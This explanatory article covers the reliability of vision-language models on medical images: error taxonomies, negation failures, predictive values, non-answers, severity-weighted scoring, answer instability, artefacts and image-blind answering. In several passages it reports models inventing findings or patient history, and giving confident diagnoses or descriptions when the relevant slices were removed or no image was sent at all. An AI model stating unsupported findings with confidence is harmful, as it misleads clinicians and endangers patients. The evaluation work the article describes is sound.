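# Reliability of vision-language models: measuring their errors and using them where mistakes are costly

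## What vision-language models do and the kinds of mistakes they make

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can upload a photograph, a scanned form or a chest X-ray and get a written answer to a question about it. The current chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all work this way. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists image interpretation, report writing and answering questions about scans among the likely medical uses, and notes that hospitals do not yet use such applications widely. Informal use is more common. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) surveyed only ten radiologists and trainees, but found widespread use among them of consumer chatbots for a first look at difficult scans.

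These models make mistakes of several different kinds, and part of the explanation lies in how the text comes about.

### How an image becomes text

*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. The software first cuts the image into a grid of small square patches. A visual encoder, a neural network already trained on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token, which describes what is at that spot along with some context from the rest of the picture. A connector then converts the visual tokens into the format that a language model uses for words. The software also converts the question into text tokens, which stand for words or pieces of words. Finally, it joins the visual and text tokens into one sequence and passes it to the language model.

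The encoder in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes images 336 pixels square and cuts them into patches 14 pixels square, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A hospital radiograph is far larger, so the software has to shrink it first, which can lose fine detail. The connector may be very simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the influential open model LLaVA, used a single matrix W, so the language model receives H = WZ, where Z is the encoder's output. Designers have kept the three-part layout since. In the version that *ConvCue* (2026) describes, the connector may also merge tokens, so that the language model receives fewer than the encoder produced.

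The language model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the words already written. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) writes this as p(y_t | y_<t, x), where y_t is the next token, y_<t the tokens so far and x the visual input. The program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. Training makes continuations more probable when they resemble what people wrote about similar images. Nothing in this loop checks the finished sentence against the image. The model can therefore produce a fluent sentence that resembles a radiology report but that the image does not support. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that one model kept 86% of its correct answers about the presence of findings when it was given no radiograph.

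Developers train a task-specific detector for one finding or one type of examination, and it returns a single score, such as 0.83 for "collapsed lung". Whoever installs it sets the threshold above which a score counts as positive. The detector can be wrong in two ways, by flagging a healthy patient or by missing a sick one. The AI tools that regulators have approved for pathology also tend to be narrow, often covering a single disease group or tissue type, according to Thirunavukarasu and colleagues. By contrast, a vision-language model that writes a report names a finding, locates it in the body, draws a conclusion and rules other things out, and it can be wrong at any of these points.

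### The kinds of mistake

Datta and colleagues sorted these errors into a taxonomy. For RadLE they collected 50 difficult cases (X-rays, CT and MRI scans), each with one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the imaging alone. They gave the cases to four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and, in August 2025, five chatbots. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. The researchers then read the models' reasoning traces, the text that a model generates before its answer, and adapted categories from the literature on radiologists' errors.

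One answer can both miss a real finding and invent a false one. In one case, a urogram, an X-ray that uses dye to show the urinary tract, showed a ureterocele, in which the lower end of the left ureter had ballooned into the bladder. Radiologists could see it clearly, but GPT-5's reasoning trace omitted it. The trace instead described multiple cysts in both kidneys, although the kidneys were normal, and the final answer was polycystic kidney disease. Datta and colleagues call the first error under-detection and the second over-detection.

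Models can also invent information about the patient that isn't in the image. For a CT scan of a Spigelian hernia (a hernia through the side of the abdominal wall), GPT-5's trace stated that the patient had already had an intussusception, a telescoping of the bowel. The model had been given only the scan and a standard instruction, with no patient history, but text accompanying such scans often mentions a past illness. The five models gave five different diagnoses for this case, all of them wrong, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace ended under the heading "Concluding with Certainty".

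Models also get locations wrong. In one case, a hydatid cyst, which is caused by a tapeworm, was in the right atrium of the heart. GPT-5's trace correctly described a cystic lesion in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the atrium. Left and right are easy to confuse because, by convention, a CT slice shows the patient's right on the viewer's left. In the hernia case, the trace of OpenAI's o3 model was interrupted by a question about which side of the patient a lesion was on.

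A model can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct observation. In one X-ray, the joint between the collarbone and the top of the shoulder blade was dislocated. GPT-5's trace included the telling sign, a raised collarbone, but its answer was a posterior dislocation of the shoulder, which is a different joint. For another patient, the trace listed a slender heart and flattened diaphragms, which are signs of overinflated lungs, but the answer was a normal chest X-ray. The taxonomy classifies this second case separately, as a communication error in which the summary contradicts the findings, though a reader who sees only the final answer gets a wrong one in both cases.

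The prompt can contribute to errors. Given an image of a foot with two abnormal bridges between the bones, GPT-5 identified both in its reasoning trace but named only one in its answer, probably because the instructions required a single diagnosis.

The taxonomy lists kinds of error without counting how often each occurs, and all its examples come from GPT-5. The paper calls under-detection prevalent, but readers can't tell from it how many findings a model misses for each one it makes up. The paper also uses labels from the psychology of human error, such as anchoring on a first guess, but describes these as observed tendencies whose mechanism it has not established. That caution is right, because a reasoning trace is itself generated text and may not record what determined the answer.

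The scores have become outdated faster than the error categories. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 51% on the same 50 cases in November 2025, ahead of the trainees. Its average over three runs through Google's programming interface was 57%. It recognised a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had misdiagnosed as intussusception. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best models now come close to radiologists in raw accuracy on a second, 200-case version of the test, but that several of them still give many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. The RadLE team had announced a new error taxonomy but not published it when the article appeared.

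RadLE's list omits misread negation, a serious gap in a field where reports routinely state what is absent. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to the problem. In a trade-press report on that study, *Study highlights reliability concerns with vision-language models in medical settings*, Iversen (2025) gives the example of a search for patients without an enlarged heart that returns patients who have one.

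Alhamoud and colleagues tested only models of the CLIP type, which write no text, so the title of their study is broader than its experiments. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for sentences, and it places both in a shared numerical space where a picture should be close to its caption. Users can then rank images by their closeness to a query, or captions by their closeness to an image. The researchers offered four descriptions of each picture that differed in what they affirmed or denied. The best score was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On one collection of photographs, CLIP picked the right description 82% of the time when it was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was a negation. The researchers' analysis suggests that this happens because the encoders place "a dog" and "no dog" in almost the same spot, as if the word "no" were missing. On chest X-rays, the performance of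 two medical models fell by 15.8% and 33.2% when the choice depended on negation. Extra training on captions that contain negations raised one general model's score from 28.6% to 56.2%, so a shortage of examples is at least part of the cause.

Models that write text also have trouble with negation, though less uniformly. Zhang and colleagues took existing questions about images, such as who wrote the book in the picture, and changed them to ask who did not write it. Across 20 models from 2024 or earlier, accuracy on two-option questions fell by an average of 29.7 percentage points. The best model fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people scored 89% on a sample of 100.

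*CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chest X-rays by asking which finding was present and offering options such as "Consolidation" (lung tissue that has filled with fluid), "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis". In 153 of 235 questions, MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, chose the option that denied a finding that was present. GPT-4o did so 25 times and LLaVA-Med, another medical model, never did. Removing the negated option raised MedGemma's accuracy from 30% to only 57% on a matched set of 210 questions, so negation explains only part of its errors.

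Fang and colleagues also propose a fix, a fixed rule that replaces "No consolidation" with "Consolidation" whenever the question asks what is present. It raises MedGemma's score to 96.6%, but that overstates the model's ability. In this test only the true finding also has a "No" version among the options, so a program could score 100% without any X-ray by picking the finding that has one. *NAST* (2026) isolates the problem more cleanly by pairing "no pneumonia" with "aerated lungs", which describes the same state without negation. Models differ so much that a hospital would have to test the particular one it means to use.

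### Four measures of error

To count mistakes, evaluators often reduce the model's text to a yes-or-no answer to one question, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. They compare it with a reference standard, the judgement or later test result against which they mark an answer right or wrong. Four measures then describe the outcome:

- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system detects.
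- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the system correctly clears.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the condition.
- Predictive value is the share of the system's answers that are correct, taken separately for positive and negative answers.

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 chest X-rays through a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 200 of the patients have a collapsed lung, a prevalence of 2%.

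| Invented example | Lung collapsed | Lung not collapsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers "yes" | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| System answers "no" | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The system detects 180 of the 200 collapsed lungs and misses 20. It also raises 490 false alarms, which is 5% of the 9,800 patients without the condition. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is (180 + 9,310) / 10,000, or 94.9%. The positive predictive value is 180 / 670, or 26.9%, so nearly three out of four "yes" answers are wrong. The negative predictive value is 9,310 / 9,330, or 99.8%.

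The low positive predictive value comes mostly from the rarity of the condition. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

If the same invented system were used on a ward where 20% of patients have a collapsed lung, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would detect 1,800 cases and raise 400 false alarms among 10,000 X-rays. Its positive answers would be correct 81.8% of the time, and its negative predictive value would fall to 97.4%. Its accuracy would hardly change, at 94.0%, even though a positive answer would be much more likely to be correct than before.

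The yes-or-no count also omits much of what the taxonomy records. A report that places the collapse in the left lung when it is in the right lung would count among the 180 successes, and a surgeon who acted on it would put the drain in the wrong side of the chest.

At the original prevalence of 2%, a system that answers "no" to every X-ray is right 9,800 times out of 10,000. It detects no collapsed lungs, yet its accuracy is 98%, about three points higher than that of the system that finds 180 of them. Whether those 180 detections justify 490 false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and accuracy gives both kinds the same weight. A hospital therefore needs to know more than a model's accuracy before using it on patients.

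## How to measure an error rate

In October 2026 the journal *Emergency Radiology* published a test of GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, on wrist X-rays. Arab 48, an Arabic-language news site, reported that the model missed 83 of 170 fractures of the distal radius, the wrist end of a forearm bone. Its accuracy was 61.6%.

The researchers took 396 frontal X-rays from MURA, a public collection from Stanford University. They started a new conversation for each image and asked a single yes-or-no question, whether it showed a fracture. The model got no symptoms, no medical history, no worked examples and no second view of the same wrist. For 26 images it gave no clear answer, and the researchers left those out of the main analysis. The remaining 370 give this table:

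| GPT-5's answer | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 87 | 59 | 146 |
| "No" | 83 | 141 | 224 |
| Total | 170 | 200 | 370 |

Sensitivity was 87 / 170, or 51.2%, and specificity was 141 / 200, or 70.5%. A program that answered "no" to every image would have had an accuracy of 54.1%, so GPT-5 was only 7.5 percentage points better.

The researchers limit their conclusions to one version of the model, one way of asking and one part of the body. Arab 48 identifies the version only as ChatGPT-5. OpenAI has released several GPT-5 models, so another team can't tell from that name which one to test. The 61.6% also depends on several choices about how to count.

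### What to count

The wrist study counts each image separately, but hospitals usually take more than one view of an injured wrist. MURA contains 40,561 images from 14,863 examinations, nearly three per examination. Someone has to choose a rule for combining the answers about individual images into one answer about the patient.

Suppose a hospital took two views and treated the wrist as broken if GPT-5 answered "yes" to either. If the model did equally well on both views and its mistakes on them were unrelated, this rule would detect 76% of fractures but clear only 50% of healthy wrists. Requiring a "yes" on both views would detect 26% of fractures and clear 91% of healthy wrists. In practice, a fracture that is hard to see in one view is often hard to see in the other, so the two rules would differ less than this.

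Written reports raise the same problem. If a report makes ten statements and one is false, the model is 90% accurate per statement, but the report still contains an error. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 90% figure, although a doctor who has to sign the report cares more about whether it contains any errors.

The chance of completing a task without a mistake falls as the number of steps grows. If a system reads each form correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of reading 100 forms without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To read all 100 correctly in 99% of runs, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per form.

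However, errors are rarely independent. They tend to cluster on bad scans or unusual layouts, which leaves more runs free of mistakes than if the same number of errors were spread independently. A later step may also correct an earlier mistake. The 37% figure assumes neither happens, so the only reliable way to measure how often a system completes a whole task is to run it on whole tasks and count the successes.

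### Who decides what is correct

MURA's labels were unsuitable for the wrist study because Stanford radiologists had marked each examination only as normal or abnormal, and a wrist can be abnormal without being broken. The researchers instead used a classification that two orthopaedic surgeons agreed on. This reference standard fit the study's question, but surgeons can't mark fractures that don't show on an X-ray.

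A later test can establish the correct answer when the image alone does not. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* describes a task-specific detector for hip fractures that researchers checked against CT or MRI scans. The evaluation included 189 fractures that were invisible or uncertain on the X-ray. The detector found 94.7% of them, radiologists 86.2% and emergency physicians 68.8%. If the researchers had used an ordinary reading of the X-ray as the reference standard, they would have counted some of the detector's correct answers as false alarms.

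Examining tissue can establish the correct diagnosis even more firmly. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) tested models on brain tumours, using the pathology laboratory's diagnosis from surgical or biopsy tissue as the correct answer in every case.

For many findings no such test exists, so evaluators rely on a panel of experts who sometimes disagree, and the reference standard has errors of its own. If 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%. A system that is truly 95% accurate scores about 90.5% if its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. Evaluators can't reliably use such a test to distinguish a 98% accurate system from a 99% accurate one.

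Evaluators can measure disagreement by having each expert label the cases alone and comparing the results before any discussion. Raw agreement is misleading when most cases are normal, because two readers who mostly answer "normal" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two readers each call 10% of X-rays abnormal, chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

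Many studies don't measure how far their experts agree before reaching a consensus. *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* had its six authors review the labels from a source database and reach a consensus, but did not measure their agreement beforehand. Consensus labels don't show which cases the experts disagreed on. Keeping those cases in the test and reporting the model's accuracy on them separately is more informative than dropping them, which would make the test easier than the actual work.

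### Which cases to include

All 50 X-rays in *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* showed a fracture, so a program that always answers "fracture" would have perfect sensitivity on this test. The authors chose these X-rays because they also wanted to test how well models describe a fracture, and they acknowledge that the design cannot measure false alarms.

More often, researchers balance the two groups. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested models on 500 children's wrist X-rays with a fracture and 500 without. Balancing the groups gives good estimates of both sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of images, but the resulting predictive values won't match those in a clinic. In the GPT-5 study, 46% of the images showed a fracture and 59.6% of the model's "yes" answers were correct. In a clinic where 10% of X-rayed wrists are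 broken, only 16% of its "yes" answers would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Cases also differ in difficulty. RadLE contains only difficult cases, so a chatbot's low score on it is not an estimate of its error rate on routine X-rays. It is also a mistake to test a chatbot on easy textbook examples and expect the same score in an emergency department.

The best protection against both is to include every eligible patient in the order of arrival. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* reports such a study of RBfracture, a commercial detector for broken limbs. The study covered 1,500 consecutive patients with suspected fractures, 500 each from hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Sensitivity was between 80% and 86% and specificity between 93% and 96%.

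Differences in case mix also make it risky to compare scores across studies. Consultant360 reports that BoneView, another task-specific detector, had 92.0% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity on frontal wrist X-rays. Both figures are far better than GPT-5's, but they come from different patients. The study of children's wrists is a fairer comparison because GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-trained detector were all tested on the same 1,000 images. The detector did better, as the study's title indicates, though all three general models are now old.

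### What to do with non-answers

GPT-5 was right about 228 of 396 X-rays and gave inconclusive answers for 26. Of its 370 clear answers, 61.6% were correct. If the inconclusive answers count as failures, the rate falls to 57.6%, which is how often a user who submitted an X-ray got a correct answer.

Sensitivity is less certain than either figure suggests, because Arab 48 does not report how many of the 26 images showed a fracture. If all of them did, the model detected 87 of 196 fractures, or 44.4%.

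When there are more non-answers, the choice of denominator can change which model looks best. Khoramfar and colleagues gave four models MRI scans from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half with a metastasis, a tumour that has spread there from elsewhere. The models had to name one of the two or answer "unsure". The table shows the results for T2-weighted scans, a type of MRI that clearly shows swelling around a tumour. The last column is calculated from the other two.

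| Model | Correct, of all patients | "Unsure" | Correct, of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.3% | 10.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.2% | 8.9% | 57.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 47.8% | 34.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.6% | 28.9% | 64.1% |

Gemini ranks first when every patient counts, but when only definite answers count, MedGemma ranks first and GPT-5.4 falls from second place to last. Some scoring rules are designed to reward a model for declining a case it would probably get wrong. Whichever rule evaluators use, readers need both the accuracy and the share of cases the model answered.

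Technical failures are also non-answers. MedGemma could not process two scans of about 160 slices each, so Khoramfar and colleagues left them out of its results. This kept the failures from affecting the comparison, but a hospital would still have had two patients without an answer. Refusals and truncated replies raise the same problem. Evaluators should decide how to count all such cases before they see the results, since afterwards it is tempting to choose the denominator that gives a lower error rate.

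### How to weigh errors by severity

A plain count of errors weights them all equally, even though missing a collapsed lung can kill a patient and missing age-related wear in the spine usually changes nothing. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for chest X-ray reports that gives more weight to errors with worse consequences.

CRIMSON compares the model's report with a radiologist's reference report. A language model, GPT-5.2, lists the abnormal findings in each and assigns every finding a weight w, following guidelines that the researchers developed with chest radiologists:

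- 1.0 for an urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with dangerous pressure in the chest;
- 0.5 for a finding that changes treatment but isn't urgent, such as a nodule;
- 0.25 for a finding worth recording that needs no action;
- 0 for a harmless or expected finding.

The weight of a finding can depend on the patient. Calcium in the wall of the aorta has a weight of 0 at age 75 but may have a weight of 0.5 at age 25. Normal findings always have a weight of 0, so a model cannot raise its score by listing healthy organs.

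A finding that appears in both reports earns credit. If the model gets an important detail wrong, such as the side of the body, GPT-5.2 records a penalty of 0.5. With e as the sum of such penalties, the credit for the finding is w × w / (w + e). The score is then

(total credit − total weight of invented findings) / total weight of findings in the reference report.

A perfect report scores 1. A report that declares an abnormal chest normal scores 0, which is the value of the blank template that a radiologist might start from. If the result is negative, a further formula compresses it so that it never falls below −1. Suppose the reference report contains one urgent finding, a collapsed left lung. The published formulas then give these scores:

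| The model's report | Score |
|---|---|
| Collapsed left lung | 1 |
| Collapsed right lung | 0.67 |
| Collapsed left lung and an invented nodule | 0.5 |
| Normal chest | 0 |
| No collapse, but an invented nodule | −0.33 |

The ranking of the reports in the second and third rows depends on the choice of weights. The report with the wrong side scores higher than the one with the invented nodule, although a drain in the healthy side would do more harm than the extra scan that the invented nodule would probably lead to. A hospital might reasonably rank the two reports the other way round.

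Baharoon and colleagues checked CRIMSON against six radiologists, who had counted the clinically significant errors in four candidate reports for each of 50 cases, each candidate chosen because it did well on a different automatic score. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of reports in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The CRIMSON score reached 0.61 to 0.71, depending on the set of reports. CRIMSON's plain count of errors reached 0.72 to 0.74, and its severity-weighted count reached 0.77 to 0.80. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.78 means the two rankings agree on the order of about 89% of pairs.

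Weighting therefore improved agreement with the radiologists by 0.04 to 0.08 over the plain count, a modest gain given that the test had 50 cases and the confidence intervals extend roughly 0.1 either way. On one of the four sets, the plain error count of an older tool called GREEN did slightly better than CRIMSON's weighted count. Much of the agreement seems to come from finding the errors rather than weighting them. However, the test may understate the benefit of weighting, because the radiologists' totals count every significant error equally.

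CRIMSON did much better than the other tools on RadJudge, a set of 30 test cases. It ranked the reports as three chest radiologists did in all 30, while GREEN did so in 10. But Baharoon and colleagues designed the cases around the same principles as CRIMSON, so its perfect result is less impressive than it seems. In a comparison of about 100 pairs of reports, CRIMSON also matched three radiologists' preferences more closely than the other tools did.

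*A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation* takes a similar approach with 12 types of radiology error. Physicians rated the risk of the errors as low, medium or high, and a score called CREST weights errors by that risk. The researchers used the framework to analyse three models' reports on 685 chest X-ray cases and found that risk profiles differed by condition, which a single average would hide. The abstract doesn't report how well CREST agrees with radiologists, so the evidence for CRIMSON is better documented for now.

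### How many cases are enough

Another 370 wrist X-rays would have given GPT-5 a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance: if researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For a proportion p from n independent cases, a common approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For GPT-5's sensitivity, n is the 170 fractures, not all 370 images, and the interval runs from 43.7% to 58.7%. For specificity, n is the 200 normal images, and the interval runs from 64.2% to 76.8%. Researchers need four times as many cases to halve an interval's width. The interval accounts only for chance. If the surgeons mislabelled some images or the sample doesn't resemble a clinic's patients, a larger sample of the same kind won't correct the error.

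The formula fails when a system makes no errors at all, because it then gives an interval of zero width, as if the error rate were known to be exactly zero. In that case, researchers can use the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3 / n on the error rate after n independent cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in those cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

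Testing 300 cases without finding an error supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%. The system reading 100 forms in a row would need a rate below 1 in 10,000, and supporting that claim takes 30,000 cases without an error. A single error among the 300 cases raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The cases have to be independent, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose a team asks ten questions about each of 30 patients' scans and gets 300 correct answers. If one scan were blurred, the model might get several of its ten questions wrong together, so the answers carry less information than 300 separate patients would. With m questions per patient and a correlation of ρ between answers about the same patient, the effective number of cases is

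n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound is 5.5% instead of 1%. Counting patients rather than answers is safest. Running the same cases five times adds no patients, though it is useful for other reasons.

A system can also do much worse on one group than its overall rate suggests. RBfracture's sensitivity for wrist and hand fractures was 75% at one of the three hospitals and between 91% and 94% at the other two, according to AuntMinnie. The gap might reflect differences in equipment or patients, or just small samples. If the 75% were based on 40 fractures, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 88%.

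Each group that matters therefore needs a large enough sample of its own. If 300 error-free cases include 15 patients from one group, they support only the claim that the error rate for that group is below about 18%. Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, reviewed 34 peer-reviewed studies and found that only four reported a fairness analysis by subgroup. They included only studies that had examined some aspect of trustworthiness, so the share among all studies of medical models is probably lower.

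### Whether the answer stays the same

A doctor who submits the same scan to a model twice expects the same diagnosis. Developers often try to ensure this by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma* used a temperature of zero with ChatGPT-5 to make its output deterministic and reproducible.

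A vision-language model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports the results of sending an identical request to Gemini 2.5 Pro five times at that setting. Accuracy averaged 73.0%, and the best and worst runs differed by 7.0 percentage points. The paper also reports tests of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in eight set-ups on 43 video clips. Depending on the set-up, 16% to 37% of the clips received a different label in at least one repeated run. According to the paper, such changes concentrate in borderline cases.

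One suggestion is to report the share of cases that a model gets right in all of three runs, alongside its average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. If it gets the same cases right in every run, that share is also 70%. If its errors fall on random cases in each run, the share is about 34%, and nobody can tell from a single run which answers to trust.

The tools that grade reports can also give the same report different scores from one run to the next. *CRIMSON* averages its results over five runs for this reason. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) found that one grader, RadMatch, gave identical scores in all five runs for only 10% of report pairs at its default settings and for 82% at temperature zero. Another grader, GREEN, gave the same scores every time.

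Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems on pathology images and found that paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, even though between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. Some answers went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. The paper calls this instability disqualifying for clinical use. That may be too strict as a general rule, since doctors also change their minds on a second reading, but a hospital can't judge how serious the problem is from accuracy alone.

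In August 2026, Khoramfar and colleagues published a more detailed test using their brain scans. An MRI scan is a stack of slices, which the models received one after another. The researchers first recorded each model's diagnosis with the slices in anatomical order. They then reversed that order, or swapped the order in which the prompt named the two diseases, or reworded the prompt. None of these changes affects the medical evidence. The table gives the share of patients whose diagnosis changed, first for contrast-enhanced T1-weighted scans and then for T2-weighted scans.

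| Model | Slices reversed | Disease names swapped | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% / 21.1% | 6.7% / 11.1% | 3.3% / 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% / 14.4% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 5.6% / 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% / 16.7% | 14.4% / 16.7% | 8.9% / 5.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9% / 48.9% | 59.1% / 67.8% | 19.3% / 27.8% |

MedGemma, the only medical model of the four, was the least stable. Changing "glioblastoma and metastasis" to "metastasis and glioblastoma" altered its diagnosis for most patients.

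Accuracy again hides much of this. When the researchers reversed the contrast-enhanced slices, Gemini's diagnosis changed for ten patients. The published percentages imply that six went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 77.8%. With GPT-5.4 on T2 scans, reversal changed 13 diagnoses, ten of them for the better. Its accuracy would have risen from 52% to 60%, which a reader might have mistaken for an improvement in the model.

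The smaller percentages are harder to interpret. For example, the confidence interval for GPT-5.4's 5.6% runs from 1.1% to 11.1%. Khoramfar and colleagues also do not report rerunning the unchanged scans as a control. They used temperature zero, but the autism study shows that answers can vary even at that setting. Some of the changes in the table may therefore not be due to slice order or wording. MedGemma's response to the swapped disease names is probably too large to be explained by this variation.

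Reversing the slices changes their order but does not mirror the pictures, so a tumour on the left stays on the left. GPT-5.4 nevertheless also changed its answer about which side the tumour was on for 20.5% of the T2 scans. The models listed the slices showing the tumour about as well as before, so a doctor who checked that a model had pointed to the correct slices would learn little about whether its diagnosis was stable.

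Stability alone isn't enough, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A model that ignored the scan would also be unaffected by the order of the slices.

### How models cope with poor images

Test collections often contain cleaner images than hospitals produce. Patients move during scans and equipment adds noise. Cheng, Ong and colleagues measured the effect of these flaws, which radiologists call artefacts, in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025).

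Cheng and colleagues took 200 images each from brain MRI, chest X-ray and optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan of the back of the eye. Half of each set showed disease. They then added noise, motion blur or uneven brightness to the images, or cropped or rotated them. Each artefact had a weak version, which left the image readable, and a strong version, which was meant to make a reliable diagnosis impossible. The right response to a strong artefact was to report the poor image quality.

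| Type of image | Average accuracy, original images | Relative change with weak artefacts | Strong artefacts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

Half the images were normal, so guessing would score 50% and the models had little accuracy to lose. The effects also varied widely around the averages. Weak noise reduced the accuracy of BiomedCLIP, a medical model that chooses between fixed labels instead of writing text, from 76.0% to 46.6% on chest X-rays. On brain scans, slight cropping raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3%.

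Artefacts can also shift the balance between the two kinds of error. On chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, weak artefacts made the Claude models more sensitive but less accurate. Cheng and colleagues think the models probably mistook the artefacts for signs of disease. A hospital that tracked only sensitivity would have wrongly concluded that the models performed better on images with weak artefacts.

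The models' ability to recognise an unusable image depended on the type of damage. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 94.5% of brain scans with strong noise and none of those with strong rotation. It is debatable whether rotation makes an image unusable, since a person can turn it the right way up, so including rotated images may make the average detection rates too low. Detection also depended on the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues required a fixed output format, a later version of the same model flagged only 5.1% of noisy brain scans, compared with 62.9% when they let it answer freely. A hospital that requires a fixed format for its records could therefore suppress warnings about unusable images.

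GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and current models may do better on these images. But Khoramfar and colleagues found a related problem in newer models. They removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, so the correct answer was "unsure". On the contrast-enhanced scans, GPT-5.4 still named a tumour type for 26.7% of patients, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 58.9% and MedGemma for 76.1%.

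## Whether a high score shows that the model used the image

When Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed the tumour, they counted any named diagnosis as an error. An ordinary multiple-choice test has no such rule, so a model that answers without usable evidence still raises its score whenever it happens to be right.

A model may be able to answer a question correctly without using the image for several reasons. The wording can reveal the answer, as in "How large is the collapsed lung?", which implies that there is one. Knowing how common a condition is also helps. In one set of questions about PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, the correct answer is "yes" 81% of the time. Test writers can unknowingly leave patterns, for example by making the correct options more detailed than the wrong ones. Many test questions are also on the public internet and may have been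 in the model's training data.

The image-blind score measures how far these clues go. It is the model's score on the same questions when the image is withheld. Dividing it by the ordinary score gives the share of accuracy that the model retains:

share retained = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image.

This ratio does not account for lucky guesses. If a model answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the image and guesses at random without it, scoring 50%, the ratio is 50 / 75, or 67%, even though the text gave no information about the answers. Subtracting the chance score of 50% from both numbers first corrects this, and the ratio becomes 0 / 25, or 0%.

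### What models do when no image arrives

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University published the best-known study of this problem, *Mirage*, in March 2026. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to models with no image attached. GPT-5 then checked whether each answer mentioned a missing image or showed any doubt. The researchers counted every answer that did neither as a mirage, their term for a confident description of an image that doesn't exist.

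The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave such answers more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number.

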